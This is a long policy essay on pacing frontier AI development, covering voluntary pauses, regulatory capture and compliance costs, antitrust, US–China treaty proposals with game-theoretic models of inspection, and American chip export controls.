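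If a developer with a four-month cycle stopped all work for 60 days, it would run at 67% of its normal speed, or 57% with a 90-day stop. The real loss would be smaller because older models could still help with research. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own, which by the same calculation would leave it at 90% or more. Its version is probably shorter partly because a company can accept more delay when its rivals have to accept it too.

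Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. But the essay announcing the delay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

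Amodei calls these steps experiments, and he accepts that voluntary action is not enough because one company that refuses could endanger everyone. Even a legal duty can bind developers unequally. Thezvi worries that a developer could satisfy a risk-assessment law by writing one document for the regulator and using another to make its real decisions, and says that Anthropic already has separate frameworks for California's law and for its own use. The careful developer would then bear most of the burden of a common rule.

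### Protection for the leaders

Smaller developers object that a common rule helps the leading companies keep their lead. Perplexity, an American AI company, told NPR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that "protects its market position", according to WKAR. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out of a market must sell themselves to an incumbent or close. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

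Their argument is strongest against a freeze, which would stop followers from improving. David Bellamy's Institute of Foundation Models, for example, would stay about six months behind. Under an approval rule, the institute could keep improving its models and win customers when they were good enough.

Still, an approval rule that slowed everyone would give the leaders some protection. Suppose it reduced every developer to 80% of normal speed. The six months of progress the institute needs to reach the leaders' present position would then take 7.5 months. Each time a leader pulled ahead, it could charge premium prices for 25% longer than before.

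A rule that covered only frontier models would have the opposite effect. If the leaders slowed to 80% of their usual pace and the institute did not slow down, its gap would shrink in a year from 6 months of normal progress to 3.6 months. The institute would have to comply only once its own models became dangerous enough to qualify. Smaller firms should therefore prefer a capability threshold to a uniform slowdown, and the leaders would have to accept losing some of their lead.

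Critics also distrust the people proposing the rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company currently winning set the pace. That objection is a good reason to give approval power to a regulator and independent evaluators instead of a committee of large developers. It does not show that the leading developers' proposal is wrong, since a rule can serve their interests and also reduce a real danger.

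### Costs for small firms

The same duties can burden a small company much more than a large one. Suppose that preparing documents, running tests and dealing with reviewers costs $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's recent rate, but 20% for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Likewise, if checking each answer to China's 70,000 questions took a minute, the job would take one person 29 working weeks, which a large company would hardly notice.

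Waiting for approval also costs money. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would use a third of its money during a two-month review, even if it kept working on other things. A delay that costs an incumbent a few weeks of extra sales could force a start-up to accept worse terms from investors.

Some ways of lightening the burden make it less equal. China lets developers with good records skip part of the review, which favours companies that have already been through it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that US officials showed their framework to the big developers, but that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Companies that have read the rules can start preparing for them before their competitors can.

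A better solution would be to publish the rules and have the state pay for testing. Exempting companies with low revenue also helps, but it can leave a dangerous model uncovered. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a hedge fund's money, and its sales would have been a poor guide to its abilities. A capability threshold would catch such a company, although someone must first run inexpensive tests to find out who is above it. Startups also dispute that the current revenue exemptions spare them extra compliance work, so legislators should check what the rules cost in practice.

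### Agreements between competitors

Developers could try to create a common rule themselves. Amodei argued that companies should set standards together because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But such an agreement might conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less.

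Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mainly through their leaders' public replies to Amodei on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone.

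The plaintiffs may have trouble proving what the companies agreed to, since Altman made a specific promise only about evaluators and Musk made none. But even if this lawsuit fails, the threat of being sued can discourage useful cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources. Felstead looks for ways American policy could allow such cooperation while protecting competition.

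The companies' leaders disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Both could be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but takes a much greater legal risk if it agrees with a rival on when to train.

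That risk also applies to having a shared evaluator get two developers to stop on the same day. A court might see this as two competitors using a go-between to limit what they sell. The arrangement would be safer if a government ordered it or explicitly authorized the evaluator to make it.

Antitrust law is a strong objection to a private pact but a very weak one to a law that imposes the same approval rule on every developer. The plaintiffs say they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not oppose companies asking the government to regulate AI. American courts generally protect lobbying for a law even when the law would reduce competition.

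### Open models and foreign training

A rule that checks only closed models encourages developers to avoid review by publishing their models for anyone to download. The White House plan has this gap. A closed model that is four months ahead of an open one is still two months ahead after a two-month review, so its developer may not lose many customers because of the exemption. But if the two models are equally capable, only the open one is available during the review. Users may also remove the open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that other people already hold.

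Legislators could close part of the gap by treating publication of a model as a release that needs approval. They could also ban cloud companies from hosting any version of a foreign model that has not passed review. The ban would cover most businesses that rent computing power, but not a person or criminal group running a downloaded copy on private machines. It would also burden researchers who use open models for harmless work, which is a reason to set the threshold high.

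Moving abroad helps a developer escape a rule about training much more than a rule about sales. A developer that leaves California for Singapore still has to comply with a sales rule if it wants American customers, but it can avoid a training rule by training where no rule applies and bringing back the finished model. A government could respond by admitting only models whose developers had followed equivalent rules during training, much as it might inspect a foreign factory before accepting its medicines. Inspectors would then need access to foreign data centres, and a developer that could manage without American customers would have no commercial reason to let them in.

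## Shared approval between rival countries

An approval rule that covered both the United States and China would need an agreement between them. If both stopped development at the same time, the gap between them would stay the same.

In Gan's fuller model, a one-year pause is only slightly safer when both countries join it than when the leader pauses alone. If safety research continues, the risk of catastrophe is 27% when both countries stop for 12 months and 29% when only the leader does. But a joint pause can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month joint pause lowers it to 2.3%.

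If the danger lasts until both countries finish their takeoffs, however, a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79%.

### A treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would let people keep using existing models but restrict the training of new ones according to how many arithmetic operations the training takes.

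| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover models well below the present frontier. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) or the equivalent would have to keep them at declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI.

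Medium-sized training runs need 2-of-2 approval. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site and agree in writing before training starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer.

An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but the body's director can change a limit immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

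This lets the director act quickly in an emergency, but either country can let the measure expire. Suppose a new algorithm made training runs of 10²³ operations dangerous. The director could lower the limit tenfold that day, but a country whose laboratories profited from the algorithm could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its consent. Deadlock would also weaken the limits gradually, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed to slow that trend, after two years a run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as many operations.

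Scher and colleagues accept that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. They expect the next closest competitor to catch up within a couple of years unless the rules apply worldwide, so an agreement between only two countries would not be enough for long.

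### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a less restrictive proposal. Many of the numbers in Gan's model came from an example by the same group. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, described through a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. The scenario also includes a ban on large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029.

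Plan A has no global regulator. The American and Chinese governments agree on what kinds of training to allow, and each regulates its own companies and can check what the other's companies are doing. China would therefore have a say in the rules but would not have to approve every American training run. This gives a rival fewer opportunities to cause delay, because it can delay the negotiation of a rule but not each model that follows the rule.

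The plan relies on a threat to make both sides keep to the deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the chips added since it began would be destroyed, possibly through switches that the rival controls. Another option is to build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

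*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a way to settle disagreements before that point, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The threat is far too large for an ordinary dispute, such as whether a new training method breaks the rules. An agreement would need smaller steps, for example suspending only the disputed method while a panel examined it for 30 days.

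Cheating is the other worry. According to a fuller summary of the interview, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and the equipment for checking them would add an estimated 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. AI Futures Project put the chance that a covert project would win at under 10% in its scenario. A reader replied that China could gain by joining and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But the deal would also slow China's declared projects, so this makes sense only if China values delaying America more than its own progress. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

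### When a keyholder is also a competitor

A rival government might gain a lot by refusing to approve a good model, whereas a testing firm gains little. Suppose an American model starts leaving security holes in the programs it writes, as in the earlier example, and the repair needs China's consent. Chinese intelligence services could benefit from every week the holes stayed open. China could also delay a new model by asking for one more test, which would give its own companies another month to catch up.

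The simplest protection is to give each country the same veto over the other. If China stalls an American model, the United States can stall a Chinese one. As with Critch and Krueger's two rival institutes, this works only if both sides have the same amount to lose. If American developers submitted ten models a year and Chinese developers four, adding a month to every review would cause ten model-months of delay for the Americans and four for the Chinese. Retaliation also requires a later release to stall, so it would not deter a country from blocking the one model that it expected to decide the race.

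A veto gives a country less competitive advantage when the agreement forbids more. Under the MIRI draft, neither country may train a frontier model, so neither can use its veto to build a better one first. But the technical body may allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and each Council member can veto those exceptions. China could block an American medical model for commercial reasons while citing safety concerns.

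Another answer is to leave individual decisions to a neutral technical body. The governments would settle the tests and deadlines in advance, and the body would only decide whether a model had passed. Its staff would have less reason to stall, but the governments would still appoint and pay them. A country can also disable such a body by refusing to fill its posts. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases.

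The veto rule matters at least as much as the staff. Under the MIRI draft, a single government can overturn the technical body's decision. If overturning a decision required both governments, neither could stall a model alone, but each would have to accept some decisions it considered dangerous. A government might tolerate that for a medical model but not for one that could design weapons. Corrections such as rollbacks and access restrictions are easier to handle, because a rival has no good safety reason to insist on approving them. An agreement could let each country make those changes alone and report them afterwards.

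### What the rival learns

A competitor that reviews a model also learns how it works. The MIRI draft requires a developer to show the technical body all of its training code and data before a medium-sized run. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can still remember useful ideas.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, compares four arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under three of them.

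| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Almost everything is public | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for others | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send anything out | 14% |
| No large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there is nothing new to see | Not applicable |

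Editing the reports prevents less than a third of the leakage, because people still remember the ideas when they leave. Preventing most of it requires confining the auditors with the researchers. The auditors' governments would then have to trust them without seeing the evidence, which would be hard for rivals. The team says its members are not security experts, so its ranking of the measures is more useful than its percentages.

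Plan A recommends total transparency. The team worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks outside scientists would catch mistakes that a few auditors would miss. Publishing everything would also reduce the reward for racing, since a company would gain little from a discovery its competitors could copy at once. The models would stay secret. Limiting data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte a second would help protect them, although a thief using the full capacity could still copy a two-terabyte model in about 23 days. All outgoing data would be public, so somebody might notice the theft.

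The leading country gives up the most under this arrangement because it has the most secrets. According to the supplement, leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch are likely to oppose it.

In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested permanently placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, while restricting publication of the research. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any dangerous breakthrough, and either could use it in secret.

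A rule on releases requires much less disclosure than a rule on training. An evaluator can test whether a finished model helps people make weapons without seeing how the developer built it, and can give the rival government only the result. To check for forbidden training methods, a government has to see how the developer trains its models. Two countries that distrust each other could therefore share control of releases more easily than control of training, but this would not address the dangers of training and internal use.

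### What each country would pay for inspection

Gan uses a simple game to find when two rivals would accept inspection and keep their promises. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. They share control equally if they both pause or both advance, but a country that advances secretly and succeeds gets all of it. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

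If both pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping a value of 1 + 2 = 3, so its payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| A country's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. Without inspection, both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

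Now suppose the two countries agree to inspections. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, each with a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting. If a country that cheats is caught with probability q, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q. Once q reaches about 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 it would get by being honest.

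The response window is how long a country has to answer its rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. If inspectors discover secret projects at an average rate of m per project per month, their chance of finding a given project within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of discovery requires m = 0.032.

Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monthly detection rate. In this case the reduction is 0.86, so cooperating yields 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 from racing. Cooperating without inspection yields 2.5, so each country can lose at most 1.5 to inspection before racing becomes the better choice. That limits the detection rate to 0.056 a month, at which inspectors need at least 6.9 months to reach the 32% chance of finding a cheat that deters cheating. If the window is shorter, inspection good enough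 to deter cheating leaves each country worse off than racing.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. A country would not gain on average by cheating, but if it tried, it would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries put their whole gain from cooperation into inspection, they would detect cheating within 12 months only 49% of the time. A government that feared an irreversible defeat might reject those odds.

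### A shrinking response window

Gan bases the leader's response window on the follower's catch-up time, calculated with a fuller version of the earlier formula. The window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey the agreement and the gap in capability stays the same, because they keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later has more compute and reaches the paused leader sooner. Catch-up takes 8.6 months if the project starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

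Any time needed to restart shortens the window. Gan does not discuss keyholders, but waiting for their consent would shorten it too. With 5.7 months left, a two-month approval process would leave 3.7 months to discover the secret project. The last two columns of the table below apply Gan's formulas to a leader that needs two months to get consent.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating | Window after a 2-month approval | Payoff with that approval |
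|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 10.0 months | 1.47 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | 8.3 months | 1.25 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 6.6 months | 0.94 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 5.1 months | 0.47 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 3.7 months | −0.26 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is worthwhile only while its payoff is at least that high. If the leader can restart immediately, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. With a one-month delay it lasts until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay until month 10.9. The three keyholders in the earlier example took 9.2 days, which would shorten cooperation only to about month 17.6. If consent took more than about five months, the agreement would not work even at the start.

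The rival must not hold a key to the restart, because it would refuse consent after its own breach, and the threat of a restart would no longer deter it from breaching. An agreement could instead let the injured country restart alone once a neutral body had confirmed the breach, and set a short deadline for that body's decision. If the country also had domestic keyholders, they could approve a restart plan in advance, including which training would resume and under what safeguards, so that they would have little left to decide in an emergency.

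Other changes can make the agreement last longer. If inspection cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 if the restart were immediate and month 25.4 if approval took two months. If the treaty also required both countries to do the same safety research and inspectors checked it, cooperation would become safer and therefore worth more, and it would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. But if inspection cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to it.

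More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If 41% of the follower's progress came from diffusion instead of 81%, cooperation would last only until month 2.5. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the same inspection cost. A treaty that suits the United States and China while China depends on American models might therefore fail once that dependence ends.

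Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, and the results are sensitive to both. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the takeoff model, which gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart it, so its threat to do so isn't credible. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

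The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited for the scheduled restart after three years would still finish the takeoff first. The 18.9 months therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack. Plan A pauses for five years at a more advanced stage, so the figure is not a forecast for it, but it does suggest that a pause that long would need cheap inspection and a quick way to restart.

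### Joining at the same time

The two governments are far from such an agreement. The US–China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 commits neither side to slowing down. Sharing information about model tests and incidents could help each government learn of a dangerous project sooner, but it does not give either one the power to withhold approval for the other's projects. President Trump has rejected combining American and Chinese efforts on AI.

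A government considering going first faces much the same pressure as the companies in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. In the earlier example of a leader six months ahead, if the leader paused six months before the follower did, its lead would shrink to 1.9 months of normal progress.

Conditional entry into force protects a country that signs early, because the treaty binds nobody until particular countries, or enough of them, have ratified it. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. An AI treaty could require ratification by both the United States and China, so either could ratify first and carry on as before until the other did. Gan's game works the same way, since neither country has to pause unless both accept the inspections.

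If a treaty can take effect only after every country it names has ratified it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named states, and 25 years later it had still not entered into force. An AI treaty should therefore name as few countries as possible. Two might be enough at first, if they used the next couple of years to bring in the countries that could catch up with them.

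Ratification doesn't prove that any country has stopped, however. The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites and register them. The article on training has no such grace period, so an honest country could be obeying the limits for four months while its rival's chips were still unaccounted for. It would be safer to start inspections first and apply the limits to both countries on the day each had checked the other's register.

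A legislature could use the same device without a treaty, by passing an approval law whose strictest parts took effect only when the rival country adopted equivalent ones. The keyholders could hire staff and practise their reviews in the meantime. But a rival could prevent those parts from ever taking effect by never passing such a law, so the condition should cover only rules that would set the country back substantially, such as long stops in training. A three-week review before release would use up little of a seven-month lead, so that requirement need not depend on the rival's law.

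## Limiting rivals through chips and computing power

If a rival refuses to accept an approval rule, a country that adopts one can still limit how much the rival gains from the delay the rule causes. A Chinese developer that wanted to exploit an American delay would need chips to train better models and to serve the customers it won. If chips were scarce, moving them from research to serving customers would slow its next model. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for military and commercial reasons. The same restrictions could reduce the advantage Chinese developers gain when an approval rule delays American ones.

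### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are easy to detect because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A seller can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can share it without losing it. Governments can also measure how much computing a set of chips can do. A few companies dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design, manufacturing and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

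Controls on chips and computing power don't help much against small systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models, including military ones, could be dangerous without using much compute, but they recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. They also expect controls to encourage smuggling, evasion and separate supply chains. All three have appeared in the dispute over chip sales to China.

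### What American companies may sell to China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest chips. The Commerce Department then began to review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent tests in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips en route to China, and a limit on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia also asked to sell its more powerful Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

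American approval did not ensure that chips reached China. Congressional records show that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 (described in Radar Online, *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales*, 2026). In July, however, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each (cited in Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

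The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. At roughly $31,000 each, the price of the older H100, that would buy fewer than 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the count may be too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. By then, Beijing was probably limiting H200 purchases more than Washington was, because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. American controls on the H200 therefore can't be the only cause of China's chip shortage, and relaxing them did not end it.

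The licensing process also has weaknesses. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address where The New York Times found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Corporate records tied the company's owners to a restricted private equity firm. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

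### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them abroad. A 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not explicitly mention renting out computing power. Companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to serve Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

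An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), issued it to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

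The rule also covers indirect access, such as a foreign company training a model for a Chinese one. A data centre abroad can need a new licence for chips it has already installed if it starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government could use those reports to help detect an American developer moving its training abroad to escape an approval rule.

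The threshold leaves a gap, because twenty unconnected data centres could each rent 700 chips to Chinese customers without a licence, for a total of 14,000. The chips would be little use for one large training run, but the customers could use them to answer their own users' questions or run thousands of small experiments.

A court might also reject the rule. BIS now claims that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

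Rented chips may matter more than chips sold directly to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales comes to less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. If so, the rule would take computing power from China and shift it to China's competitors.

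Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement works. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known current case, in which Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

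Congress may soon tighten the controls. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills were not yet law.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
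| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a way of revealing illegal diversion |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The 18-month figure comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the act that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require the security mechanisms. These could include periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could return the chips before the visit. Random visits would make that harder.

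### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an opinion column against the three bills. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, also concluded that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market.

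Computing power depends on how powerful the chips are as well as how many there are. If a Huawei chip were half as powerful as an H200, for example, the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would provide about twice as much computing power as everything Huawei shipped in those six months. Admitting them would still give China a great deal of computing power, but it would also reduce its companies' need to buy from Huawei.

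China's domestic chip supply will probably make American controls less effective over time. How quickly this happens depends partly on equipment, since Chinese factories still buy foreign machines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography equipment, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act could therefore slow the growth of China's chip supply, which a ban on finished chips can't do.

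Chip controls also leave China's other sources of progress, such as distillation and more efficient training methods, largely intact.

### How much time controls buy

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how long a follower takes to catch a leader that has stopped. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind had a ratio of diffusion to own research (u) of 3.9 and caught up in 12 months.

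Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Halving the follower's compute therefore multiplies its own research speed by √0.5, or 0.71. Diffusion stays the same, so u rises from 3.9 to 3.9/0.71 = 5.5. Catch-up time rises from 12 months to ln(6.5)/0.132, or about 14 months.

These figures use the same formula for other changes in compute:

| Follower's compute | Its own research speed | Catch-up time |
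|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 141% | 10.0 months |
| Unchanged | 100% | 12.0 months |
| Cut by a quarter | 87% | 12.9 months |
| Halved | 71% | 14.2 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 50% | 16.4 months |
| Cut by 90% | 32% | 19.6 months |

The calculation assumes that the leader stops completely, the cut takes effect the same day, and the follower's compute stays constant afterwards. If China had been short of chips for years beforehand, it would probably have started further behind. The Institute for Progress figures imply that halving China's compute would add 3.25 months to its lag, compared with the two months gained here.

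Fully enforcing the rental rule would halve a Chinese developer's compute if rented chips supplied half of it. If they supplied a quarter, the leader would gain less than one month.

Gan's Proposition 5 shows how small changes affect catch-up time. With a six-month lead, cutting the follower's own research speed by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds the same amount if catch-up takes twice as long as the lead. But assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute, slowing research by 10% requires a 19% cut in compute.

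Proposition 5 also makes the estimate less sensitive to how much the follower relies on diffusion, one of its most doubtful inputs. For a small cut in research speed, the time gained depends on the size of the lead and not on this reliance. Even if compute is halved, a follower that starts six months behind is delayed by 2.1 months if diffusion supplies 80% of its progress, 2.3 months if it supplies half and 2.5 months if it supplies none.

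The square-root assumption matters more. The follower would need 4.4 more months to catch up if halving compute halved research speed, but only 1.1 more if research speed scaled with the fourth root of compute.

In Gan's fuller model, cutting the follower's own speed by 25% raises catch-up time to 13.5 months. This takes a 44% cut in compute under the square-root rule. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises catch-up time to 13.3 months. Compute normally doubles every six months in the model, so halving growth means the follower's compute doubles once a year, only slightly faster than Huawei's shipments grew. None of these calculations includes the cost of the controls.

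The extra time improves safety mainly if the leader uses it. If the leader still stops for only 12 months, either change lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 28%. If it stops for as long as it can without being overtaken and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 24%. These figures assume the danger ends when the first country finishes.

Two extra months would cover about three approval reviews of three weeks each, even if all research stopped during them. That would be enough for a moderate approval rule, but not for one that stopped development for a year at a time.

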